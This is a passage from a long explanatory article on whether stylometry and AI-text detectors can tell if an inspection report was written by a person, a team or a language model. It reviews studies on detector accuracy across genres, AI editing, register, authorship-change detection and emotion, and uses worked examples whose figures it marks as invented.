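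A likely reason is that a model writing from scratch generates every word, while an editing model starts with a person's words and changes them as instructed. Requests for concision lowered entropy by 0.61 and raised lexical diversity by 0.80, whereas requests for more detail raised entropy by 0.47 and barely changed lexical diversity. Length probably contributes, because six of the eight types of edit shortened the texts on average, which tends to raise lexical diversity and lower entropy.

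Shan and colleagues identify a sharp fall in lexical density, of 3.10, as the main trace of editing. But their figures for each type of edit show almost no change in lexical density for grammar corrections and small rises for everything else. These are hard to reconcile with that fall, so an examiner should not rely on lexical density as a sign of editing.

The classifiers had much more trouble telling human text from AI-edited text than from AI-generated text. Their score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The 14 features scored 0.97 for human against AI-generated text and 0.98 for AI-edited against AI-generated text, but only 0.80 for human against AI-edited text. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, they caught 34% of the edited texts. EditLens, which takes the words themselves as input, caught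 91%.

Shan and colleagues trained a classifier to choose between all three origins, and it labelled 32% of the edited texts as human and only 6% as AI-generated. If a chatbot tidied the engineer's draft, a comparison based on these features could easily miss the chatbot's part.

### Accuracy within one kind of text and elsewhere

Stylometry can work on short texts if they are all of one kind. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, took the opening sentences of 2,424 Wikipedia articles and had six models describe the same subjects in about ten sentences. They put all texts on a subject in the same set, either training or test, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the topic. They also removed punctuation from the features after finding that it partly reflected how they had cleaned the Wikipedia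 text.

Accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 1.0 when the classifier used frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. It was lowest for distinguishing between two models, Llama 2 and Orca, and at least 0.98 for distinguishing Wikipedia texts from those of any one model. The Wikipedia texts contained more names and dates, and GPT-4 overused words such as "significant", "notable" and "despite".

These differences are partly specific to encyclopaedia writing and might not appear in a letter or a story. Przystalski and colleagues also tried their method on an existing benchmark in which the training texts were tweets, instructions and legal documents, and the test texts were reviews and news. Their two sets of features had F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.54, compared with 0.66 for a simple baseline and 0.81 for the best entry in the original competition. Changing the model reduced accuracy less than changing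 the genre did. When they left GPT-4's texts out of the training data, the classifier still detected 88% of them.

Pudasaini and colleagues investigated this kind of failure in March 2026. They trained four standard classifiers, each on 30 features, using one of two text collections. PAN's 2025 collection contained essays, news and fiction. The other, from a contest at the computational linguistics conference COLING, covered more kinds of text, including student essays, scientific papers and peer reviews. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four classifiers.

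| Training collection | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 0.95–0.97 | 0.67–0.77 |
| COLING | 0.78–0.83 | 0.76–0.80 |

The classifiers trained on PAN were excellent on similar texts but poor on COLING. Those trained on COLING did about equally well on both collections, perhaps because their training texts were more varied.

Even a score near 0.8 can come with a high false-positive rate. In a test of 10,000 COLING texts, the best COLING-trained classifier missed only 139 of the 6,280 AI texts, but it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Its F1 was still 0.81, because F1 for the AI class doesn't count correctly identified human texts. A program that labelled every text as AI-written would score 0.77 on the same test, and none of the PAN-trained classifiers scored higher than 0.77 on COLING.

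Detection rates fell unevenly on text from new models. The best PAN-trained classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING-trained classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. Its low miss rate on GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that it can tell AI writing from human writing, because it also readily flagged human writing.

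Pudasaini and colleagues traced many of the COLING errors to paragraph breaks. The AI texts that the classifier caught typically had one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged, while the human texts it recognised typically had 17. The classifier could therefore wrongly flag an honest writer's report after the writer pastes it into a form that removes line breaks. The wrongly flagged texts were also shorter, averaging 221 words against 421 for the human texts it recognised.

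Formatting cannot be the whole explanation. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed headings, lists and stock chatbot phrases before training, and asked the models generating text to match the length of the human texts. Their detectors, which were also language models, were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on. Accuracy still fell as low as 57% when detectors trained on scientific abstracts were tested on news articles. After correcting for the number of linguistic features tested, Xia and colleagues found no single feature that explained the drop in accuracy from one kind of text to another.

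Combining classifiers can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined their four PAN-trained classifiers and tested them on a third collection, the average F1 was 0.95, against 0.64 for the best PAN-trained classifier alone. The combined COLING-trained classifiers scored 0.87, up from 0.79. Accuracy therefore doesn't always drop on unfamiliar texts, but the size of any drop is hard to predict without a test.

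The editor therefore can't apply the 98% figure from Wikipedia introductions, or the 92% figure from Shan and colleagues' five domains, to a report on a footbridge. The editor needs the error rate on inspection reports, and measuring it would require one set of reports written by engineers and another written by the models someone could plausibly have used.

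## Does an even register point to a machine?

The footbridge report keeps one tone for twelve pages, which was the editor's first reason for suspecting a machine. But "it all sounds the same" can mean either that one document keeps the same tone throughout or that several documents resemble one another. A novelist might write each book in one steady voice and choose a new voice for the next. Most research on AI writing measures how much documents resemble one another, but the editor has only one document.

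### Measuring register

Linguists often measure register with 67 features that Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. Most are rates of a grammatical construction.

| Feature | Example | Alternative without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "We advise replacement of the cable" | "We advise you to replace the cable" |
| Agentless passive | "The cable was inspected in May" | "An engineer inspected the cable in May" |
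| Contraction | "The cable didn't hold" | "The cable did not hold" |
| First-person pronoun | "We saw rust on the cable" | "The cable had rust on it" |
| Present participial clause | "The cable snapped, dropping the deck" | "The cable snapped and the deck fell" |

A single rate is hard to interpret, so Biber looked for features that rise and fall together and grouped them into six dimensions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) explains how these work. The first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" writing. Involved text has short words and many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe". The second measures narrative, using features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which are common in fiction and rare in contracts.

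A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum:

*D* = *w*₁z₁ + *w*₂z₂ + … + *w*ₙzₙ

Here *z* is the z-score of a feature's rate and *w* is its weight, which is negative for features associated with the opposite end. Suppose a dimension has only two features, contractions with a weight of 1 and nominalisations with a weight of −1. A report with contractions one standard deviation below average and nominalisations two above would score −1 − 2 = −3, near the informational end. A chat message with the reverse pattern would score 3.

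### How models' grammar differs from people's

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the writer's own second passage. A classifier using 66 of Biber's features misclassified 4.2% of the model texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as model-written.

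GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations at 2.1 times. It used agentless passives about half as often as people did, so frequent passives are a poor sign of machine writing. Llama 3 models that had not been trained to follow instructions were much closer to human rates, which suggests that this training produces the dense, noun-heavy style.

These results concern models that use the wrong register for a genre, which is different from keeping to one register. Dense prose stands out in a television script but is normal in an inspection report. When Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, the one with more training as a chatbot differed mainly in fiction, while news and academic texts stayed relatively stable. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers also did much worse on scientific abstracts, and some did no better than guessing.

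Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, studied writing closer to a technical report. They compared 691 data analysis reports that students wrote in 2021 and 2022, 278 articles by statistics experts and 4,908 passages by four models, the newest from October 2025. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, looks for weighted sums of features that differ widely between groups relative to the spread within each group. It classified 99.46% of the 1,470 test texts correctly, making eight errors, and never mistook a student report for a model's. Since 1,227 of the test texts came from models, a program that always answered "model" would have scored 83%.

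First-person pronouns had the largest weight in separating models from people, followed by "be" as a main verb and "there" in phrases such as "there are 47 observations". All three pointed towards a person. Longer words and nominalisations pointed towards a model, though nominalisations had less than a quarter of the weight of first-person pronouns. Contractions hardly mattered.

However, the students had written statistics reports, while the models had continued journal articles from the academic part of the collection that Reinhart and colleagues built. Describing a dataset for a class gives more reason to write "we" and "there are" than continuing a journal article does, so some of the 99.46% probably reflects the difference between the assignments. A fairer test would have given the models the students' datasets and instructions.

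### Sameness across many documents

There is better evidence that a model's documents resemble one another. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven models by adding up the variances of all 67 features across 600 texts. The models' texts generally varied less than people's in news, stories, instructions and academic writing, but more in imitation conversation. In academic writing, the kind closest to an inspection report, two of the seven models were within the human range.

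As with O'Sullivan's short stories, some of this could come from comparing one model with many people. But *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how writing changed from year to year and found that 70–80% of the features it measured fluctuated significantly more in human writing than in models'. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found very little difference in grammar among models, while the 12 *New York Times* writers it examined differed more from one another than from a model.

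The prompts account for some of the sameness. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had models imitate Donald Trump's tweets. The 3,000 real tweets contain about 5,000 different words, while 3,000 imitations by Gemini 1.5 Pro contain only about 600. But Alsadhan requested tweets on two subjects, economics and healthcare. The gap was much smaller for imitations of Walt Whitman's poems, where the topics were drawn from Whitman's own. Whitman's lexical diversity was 0.115, and the models' ranged from 0.054 to 0.102.

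Changing a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable words, does not seem to change its register much. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, raising one Llama model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 82.2% to 79.5%.

These findings could be useful to an investigator with fifty reports, supposedly by fifty different engineers, if the engineers had not all used one template. They are much less useful to an editor with one report, because a model can write a hundred similar reports that each vary normally from page to page.

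### Evenness within one document

Human writing is often uneven. Milička and colleagues compared the first 500 words of human texts with what followed and found that the later parts were on average more informational. They therefore judged each model's shift in style against the usual difference between two parts of a human text. In English, one version of Llama 3.1 wrote continuations that were about as close to the original style as the writers' own.

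Reports also change register because their sections have different purposes. Colando and colleagues divided each student report into five equal parts. They estimated from each part's style how likely it was to belong with the complete student reports from before ChatGPT, rather than with the experts' or the models' writing.

| Part of the report | Reports from 2021–22 | Reports from 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
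| First (introduction) | 32.6% | 26.9% |
| Second (data) | 91.5% | 85.6% |
| Third (methods) | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Fourth (results) | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Fifth (discussion) | 75.2% | 61.0% |

The introductions already stood out before ChatGPT existed. The gap between the introduction and the methods section was 65 percentage points in the earlier reports and 67 in the later ones. Colando and colleagues think many of the later students used chatbots, especially for introductions and conclusions. If so, the chatbots did not make the reports more even by this measure.

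Studies of fully AI-written documents disagree. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) argues that the predictability of the wording fluctuates more in human text, because people change topic and tone abruptly. *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. In 200 documents, a related measure shifted 73.8% more between segments in AI text than in human text. An AI system did about 95% of the work on that paper, which advises readers to be cautious. Both papers measure how predictable the words are rather than their register.

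Sentence length is easier for an editor to check. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people mix long and short sentences more than models do, so the standard deviation of sentence length tends to be lower in AI text. But a writer who follows a strict template might also produce a low figure. The editor's assumption that a machine would write a more even report than an engineer is therefore unproven.

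### The Maastricht Treaty and other even writing

The Maastricht Treaty is a good example of even prose that no machine wrote, since negotiators from twelve governments settled its text decades before chatbots. The organisers of PAN's 2025 detection competition included an extract among 22 human texts of 350–700 words. Most detectors gave some likelihood of machine authorship to the extract and to an introductory article on language models, but every detector classified the other 20 texts as human.

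Bevendorff and colleagues report an average error rate of 15% on the human texts and attribute all of it to these two. That can't be right if every text counts equally, because two texts out of 22 are only 9%. The result also doesn't show that most detectors would have labelled the treaty AI-written, because a detector can give a text some likelihood of being machine-written without labelling it that way.

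The result also doesn't establish that evenness misled the detectors. Detectors respond to many features, and the treaty may be predictable to a model because the training data included copies of it. But the organisers also tested the Book of Esther and several well-known books, which are widely copied too, and none of these misled the detectors. Wikipedia articles on saffron and free trade also passed, so a neutral tone was not enough to mislead them. The treaty's fixed formulas and repeated terms are a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this by rewriting the extract.

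Treaty drafters repeat terms because a lawyer could argue that a new word has a new meaning. Technical standards use "shall" for every requirement for much the same reason, and auditors take much of the wording of their opinions from professional rules. Templates have a similar effect. Iakovlev and Littvay's work on Congressional reports suggests that a shared format can affect measurements of style as much as the author does.

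Copy-editors remove unevenness, and many writers now give that job to a chatbot. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31–56% even when asked for minimal edits, and used 40–87% more adjectives. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. An engineer who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a lively draft could therefore get back an impersonal one.

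Many people using the same tools may also start to write alike. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts, reported in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that language models are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the variance of linguistic complexity dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared.

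People writing in a second language may keep to constructions they trust. This could make their prose even, and some detectors may wrongly flag it as AI-written. But their register is not necessarily machine-like. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, summarises two studies from 2024 that compared students of English with GPT-3.5. In one, the students used fewer nominalisations and more words such as "might", and in the other they wrote more personally. Both studies compared average style, so they don't show how much the style is likely to vary within a second-language writer's report.

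### Comparing five segments with a baseline

Suppose the editor divides the footbridge report into five segments of 1,000 words and counts the nominalisations in each. The figures in this example are invented. The segments are long enough, since Nieth and colleagues treat Biber's features as stable in texts of about 400 words or more.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalisations | 44 | 55 | 50 | 59 | 47 |

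The mean is 51. To find the variance, the editor squares each segment's distance from the mean, adds the squares and divides by one less than the number of segments:

*s*² = (49 + 16 + 1 + 64 + 16) / 4 = 36.5

If nominalisations turned up at random at a steady rate, as in the simple formula for the *Federalist* papers, the variance would on average equal the mean, 51. The report therefore varies no more than we would expect by chance from a writer who never changed register. The editor still has to find out how often engineers' reports are this even, though it may look suspicious.

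The editor collects 20 inspection reports by engineers and has language models write 20 more from similar briefs. The engineers' reports should date from before ChatGPT, because later ones may contain AI editing. Colando and colleagues, for instance, found that present participle use had risen by 0.93 standard deviations in the students' later reports. The editor divides every report in the same way, to compare introductions with introductions, and adds 20 newspaper features to see how a badly chosen baseline would affect the results.

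| Comparison texts | Number with a variance of 36.5 or less |
|---|---|
| 20 inspection reports by engineers | 8 (40%) |
| 20 inspection reports by models | 12 (60%) |
| 20 newspaper features by journalists | 1 (5%) |

The likelihood ratio is only 60 / 40 = 1.5 with the engineers' reports as the human baseline, but it would be 60 / 5 = 12 with the newspaper features. An editor who reads features all day might well have the second comparison in mind, and would then overestimate the strength of the evidence eightfold.

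Even the 1.5 is uncertain, because sets of 20 reports could easily differ by this much by chance. A larger sample could show that models' inspection reports vary more than engineers' do, as Weng and colleagues' result might suggest. An even register would then be evidence of a human author. Without a baseline, the editor doesn't know whether it points to a machine or a person.

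## Was it one writer or a team?

The even style of the footbridge report could have come from one careful engineer or from five engineers with a strict editor. One way to investigate is style change detection, which compares parts of a document with one another and so needs no comparison texts. The number of writers also matters for the editor's second cue, single-theory framing, because a team might disagree about the cause and leave traces of that in its report.

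### Finding where the style changes

The analyst splits the document into segments, measures the style of each one, compares neighbouring segments and marks a boundary wherever the difference is large enough. A segment can be a section, a paragraph or a sentence. Long segments give steadier counts, but the analyst will miss any change of author inside one.

In this example with invented figures, the editor splits the report into five segments and calculates z-scores for three function words. Burrows's Delta then measures how much each segment differs from the one before.

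| Segment | the | of | but | Delta from previous segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the editor marks one boundary, between segments 3 and 4. A threshold of 0.25 would add another between segments 4 and 5. The editor should choose the threshold by testing it on reports whose authors are known.

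A boundary may have nothing to do with authorship. Segment 4 might be where the report turns from describing the bridge to giving test results. In the student reports that Colando and colleagues studied, style changed sharply between the introduction and the methods. An engineer could also create a boundary by pasting in a page from a technical standard.

Most recent systems use embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates for a piece of text. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, trained a model to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. A second program uses the embeddings of two neighbouring sentences, and the differences between those embeddings, to estimate the probability that the sentences have different authors.

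### From a yes-or-no question to single sentences

PAN has run competitions on documents with several authors since 2016. At first it asked entrants to group a document's passages by author, and in 2017 to find the exact points where the style changed. Both tasks proved too hard for the methods of the time. For 2018 the organisers therefore asked only whether a document had one author or several, as Kestemont, Tschuggnall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Overview of the Author Identification Task at PAN-2018*. They took the texts from a question-and-answer website and kept each document to one topic, because otherwise a program could have told a writer on the First World War from a writer on programming languages by vocabulary alone.

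As methods improved, the organisers made the task harder again. In 2019 they asked for the number of authors, from 2020 for changes between paragraphs, and in 2022 for changes between sentences.

| Year | Question | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One author or several? | 89% of documents correct |
| 2022 | Does the author change between these sentences? | F1 of 0.72 |
| 2024 | Does the author change between these paragraphs? | F1 of 0.991 (easy), 0.887 (medium), 0.863 (hard) |
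| 2025 | Does the author change between these sentences? | F1 of 0.959 (easy), 0.825 (medium), 0.830 (hard) |

The documents changed along with the questions, so the table doesn't measure progress exactly. The 2022 figure also leaves out an entry that got a nearly perfect result by searching for the texts online. This defeated the purpose of the competition, but an online search is a sensible step for an investigator.

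The 2024 figures come from *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2024* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024). The best scores in 2025 were only 0.03 to 0.06 lower, even though sentences contain less evidence than paragraphs.

### Reddit sentences and the help from topic

Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, describe how the organisers built the 2025 documents. They collected discussions from four Reddit forums, on world news, politics, history and legal advice. They removed quotations, links and emojis, split the posts into sentences and measured how similar the sentences were in meaning and style. They then joined sentences by different people into documents and sorted these into three sets of 6,000:

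- In the easy set, each document covers several topics and the styles differ noticeably.
- In the medium set, topics vary less and the styles are closer.
- In the hard set, each document has one topic and the styles are similar.

Twelve teams entered and were scored on macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "change" and the F1 for "no change". A program that never marked a change would score about 0.44 on the easy set, so about four in five pairs of neighbouring sentences there had the same author.

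Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025) describe their system, one of the twelve, in *Team "better_call_claude"*. The system combines each sentence's embedding with information from the rest of the document before comparing neighbouring sentences. This helps with very short sentences, which contain almost no evidence of style. The paper's summary gives scores of 0.923, 0.828 and 0.724 on the three sets, while the official results are 0.929, 0.815 and 0.731.

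Either way, the score fell by about 0.2 between the easy and hard sets. The same trained system handled all three sets, so the fall must come from differences in the documents. Sentence length doesn't explain it, because the hard set's sentences were slightly longer. Topic changes had probably been helping the system, since one that relied on style alone would lose nothing when the topic stopped changing. But the organisers had also made the styles more alike, so we can't tell from the fall how much each change contributed.

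By contrast, the two best systems overall dropped by about 0.13 from easy to medium and then scored slightly higher on the hard set. It seems that either losing the remaining topic variety had little effect on them or something else made up for the loss.

The discussions contained other clues, none of which would help with a report on a footbridge. More than a tenth of the sentences were exact copies of others, and a moderators' reminder to be courteous appeared 3,296 times. Many people began their replies with words such as "Exactly" or "Yeah", which Sung and colleagues suspect the systems learned to recognise. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their system gains more from the order and arrangement of sentences than from pure style.

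Schmidt and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general chatbot, with only written instructions and no special training. It did fairly well, scoring 0.856, 0.818 and 0.661, which is marginally better than their own system on the medium set and clearly worse on the other two.

### Fan fiction in 2026

For 2026 the organisers switched to fan fiction, amateur stories about characters from existing works. Bevendorff and colleagues explain that fan fiction provides longer passages on one topic while still letting the organisers control where the author changes. It also contains fewer of the conversational replies that may have helped in 2025.

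Sung and colleagues ran several systems, including the one with the best average score in 2025, on both years' material. Their own best system combined two kinds of embedding and used several sentences on each side of a possible boundary.

| System | Material | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 entry, run again | Reddit | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 |
| Best 2025 entry, run again | Fan fiction | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
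| Sung and colleagues' combined system | Reddit | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Sung and colleagues' combined system | Fan fiction | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

Both systems scored perfectly on the easy fan fiction set but did much worse on the other two sets than they had on Reddit, even though the new training data contained about ten times as many sentences. This supports the suspicion that the earlier scores depended partly on features of online discussion.

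The fan fiction scores are not official competition results. They may also be too high, because Sung and colleagues used the same validation texts to choose their decision threshold, select the best version of each system, and calculate the scores they report.

Their tests on other kinds of writing are more relevant to the footbridge. In each of five genres, they joined passages by two to four authors and trained classifiers on the combined texts. The better kind of embedding gave an F1 of 0.913 for posts from science and technology forums, but the best result for instructions was only 0.694. Instructions follow a standard format and repeat technical terms, as inspection reports do.

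### Why finding no change doesn't show a single author

PAN joined sentences from people who were not writing together and had no reason to match one another's style, whereas real co-authors often do. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that current datasets don't represent authors who are trying to write one coherent text.

A team can remove the stylistic boundaries between its members' writing in several ways. The members may draft each sentence together, one member may rewrite every section at the end, or the team may have a chatbot rewrite the whole draft in its own style. In the last case, an examiner could look for signs of the chatbot instead, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that detectors often misjudge texts of mixed origin.

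Software can even help a team hide where one writer stops and another starts. According to Kestemont and colleagues, one of the first programs for detecting boundaries between co-authors was meant to show a team where its style was inconsistent so it could smooth out the differences.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a method finds no change in 85% of reports by one engineer and in 70% of reports by teams with a final editor. A finding of no change then has a likelihood ratio of 85 / 70, or about 1.2, in favour of a single author, which is almost no evidence. The same method might find a change in nearly every document that PAN had joined together.

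A system may also mistake one writer for a team. Every document in PAN's 2025 sets had at least two authors, so the scores don't show how systems handle a text by one person. A 5,000-word report has about 250 sentences, so there are about 249 places where the author could change. If a system wrongly marks 2% of those places, it will find about five changes in a report by one engineer. The yes-or-no question from 2018 is therefore closer to what the newspaper editor needs to know.

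Researchers usually have more evidence to work with when a text really did have several authors. Schmidt and colleagues point to research on *Henry VIII*, a play by William Shakespeare and John Fletcher, and on *Psyché*, a French play of 1671. For *Henry VIII*, Plecháč (2021), *Relative contributions of Shakespeare and Fletcher in Henry VIII*, moved a window through the play and compared the common words and verse rhythms in each stretch with those in the candidate authors' known work. The results largely agreed with a division of the play that the scholar James Spedding proposed in 1850. For *Psyché*, the publisher's note to readers says which parts Molière and Pierre Corneille put into verse, so researchers can check their methods against it.

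These studies concern long works by known candidates who mostly wrote separate scenes. Schmidt and colleagues warn that such large divisions may be too coarse for questions about paragraphs or sentences. The footbridge editor also has no list of candidates. Iakovlev and Littvay studied a problem closer to the editor's. They looked for separate speechwriters in Trump's and Orbán's scripted speeches and did not find any.

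### When the team consists of language models

A "team" may also be a set of language models that each write part of a document. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell such models apart. The texts came from TRUST, a system in which several models act as advocates and assess a political statement before a supervising program scores it.

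Dietrich gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, and removed labels that identified the models. A fifth category, "unknown", contained texts by two other models. Each model assessed 55 statements five times. Dietrich trained a small language model on these assessments to identify which category each belonged to, then tested it on assessments of 24 new statements so that it could not succeed by recognising the subject. Its F1 was 0.978 overall, perfect for Claude and Mistral and lowest for Gemini, at 0.945.

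In a related test, about 440 training texts gave nearly the same accuracy, but with 220 the F1 fell to 0.866. Without any examples, Claude identified the right model about 70% of the time, and with 40 labelled examples its F1 rose to 0.996. Llama 3.3, also without examples, was right about 24% of the time, no better than guessing among four models.

Some differences were easy to see, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". But overall, one model's assessments of different statements shared little more vocabulary than assessments by different models did. The average similarities were 0.104 and 0.082, respectively, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The classifier must have relied on something narrower than general vocabulary. It may have used formatting, since Dietrich notes that Claude laid out its answers consistently.

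Each text in this study had a single author, so the classifier never had to find a boundary between authors. If another model had merged the assessments into one report, much of the evidence might have disappeared. Dietrich proposes paraphrasing the models' answers to hide which model wrote them. The study also doesn't show whether one model playing three roles would look like three writers. Because the training data included examples of the "unknown" category, it's unclear how the classifier would label text by an entirely new model.

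### Do teams leave out rival explanations?

A reader could take the footbridge report's single explanation as a sign of one author, reasoning that five engineers would have disagreed, or as a sign of a team that had settled its differences before writing.

Real team reports reach one conclusion and also discuss the explanations they reject. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge, which killed 13 people. Its 2008 report, *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, attributes the collapse to steel connecting plates that the designers had made too thin. It also lists causes the investigators ruled out, including corrosion, existing cracks, temperature and movement of the piers. The report avoids single-theory framing because readers can see the other explanations and why the investigators rejected them.

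The need to agree can also remove uncertainty from a text. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticised that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which hundreds of scientists helped write. The report's numerical range for sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the scientists could not agree on how to estimate them. The report mentioned the omission, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have seen more agreement than there was.

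Some rival explanations may disappear before anyone starts writing. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four chose between candidates for a student office. When the researchers divided the information so that each member knew different facts in favour of the best candidate, the groups usually chose someone else. They talked mostly about what everyone already knew. Similarly, if only one of five engineers had noticed a cracked bearing, the team's draft might never mention it.

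These cases show that both outcomes occur in team reports, but not how often each does. The type of document probably matters more than the number of authors. Accident investigators have to rule out other causes, whereas a two-page summary for a town council may have room for only one cause.

### Do language models settle on one explanation?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known research on the diversity of models' ideas, found that models repeat both themselves and one another. The researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. This is a different question from whether a text was written by one writer or a team.

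This is sameness across many answers, whereas single-theory framing concerns one document. A model that listed the same five possible causes of a collapse every time would produce very similar reports, none of them with single-theory framing. A model that chose one cause at random for each report would produce a diverse collection in which every report had a single theory.

The prompt probably matters a great deal, because it can supply one cause or ask for several. The TRUST system gets competing assessments of the same statement from critical, balanced and charitable advocates, so models can produce rival accounts when asked.

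Li and colleagues found that human texts report who said something more often than AI texts do. This is a slight hint that human texts consider more explanations, since quoting someone is one way to introduce a rival view. But a writer can also quote ten people who all give the same explanation, so the finding doesn't measure how many explanations a text considers.

### An experiment that could test the cue

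No study seems to have tested whether presenting only one theory distinguishes machines from people, or single authors from teams. A researcher could test this with evidence files from real structural failures. Some files should point clearly to one cause and others should leave two or three open, because mentioning only one cause is reasonable when the evidence allows only one.

Single engineers, teams of engineers, single models and groups of models would write reports from the same files, with the same instructions and word limit. Some models should get a neutral prompt and others a prompt that names the cause. Readers who didn't know who or what had written each report would then record how many causes it mentions, how many it weighs against the evidence, and whether it settles on one. Two people should read every report to check that the categories are clear enough for them to agree.

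The experiment would need to be large. With 40 reports in each group, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a true difference between 50% and 60% could easily go unnoticed. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 5 points.

The researcher should also keep the teams' notes and drafts. If a rival cause appears in the notes but not in the final report, comparing them with the report would show when the team dropped it, and whether the engineers rejected it on the evidence or an editor cut it to save space.

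## Does a lack of emotion point to a machine?

The footbridge report describes two deaths without anger or regret, which was the editor's third reason for suspecting a machine. The belief that machines write without emotion combines three separate claims:

- AI text expresses less emotion than human text.
- AI text expresses different emotions, such as more joy and less anger.
- The emotion in AI text varies less, either within a text or between texts.

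Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model that filled every hotel review with delight would express a lot of emotion but with little variation. The editor noticed a lack of emotion, so only evidence that AI text expresses less emotion would directly support the suspicion.

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest way to measure emotion is to count words from a list. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions, including anger, fear, joy and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that many psychologists use, sorts words into more than 90 categories, several of them emotional. The score is a percentage:

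emotion score = 100 × emotion words / all words

Researchers sometimes subtract the negative score from the positive one, as in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*. A text with 5% positive words and 2% negative words then scores 3. Scores for short texts are unstable, because a single word makes up 5% of a 20-word message.

Word lists also ignore context, which is a problem in technical prose. "Stress", "fatigue" and "failure" are ordinary engineering terms, but a list might count them as negative emotion, so a calm inspection report could appear gloomy. But "Two people died when the deck fell" might score zero because it contains no words for feelings.

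A trained classifier learns from texts labelled by emotion and considers words in context, but it still makes many mistakes. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) cites 66% accuracy for a classifier built on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, compared with about 14% for guessing. That test contained equal numbers of texts for each emotion, so the accuracy could be quite different on reports that are nearly all neutral. Many classifiers also give one label to a whole text, and a single angry sentence in a twelve-page report might not change it.

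### Conflicting results on news

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, collected 13,371 *New York Times* articles from late 2023 and early 2024. They gave six models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and had them write the rest of the paragraph. A DistilRoBERTa classifier then labelled the human and machine versions by emotion. The table leaves out surprise, the rarest label.

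| Label | Human paragraphs | Model paragraphs (range across six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |

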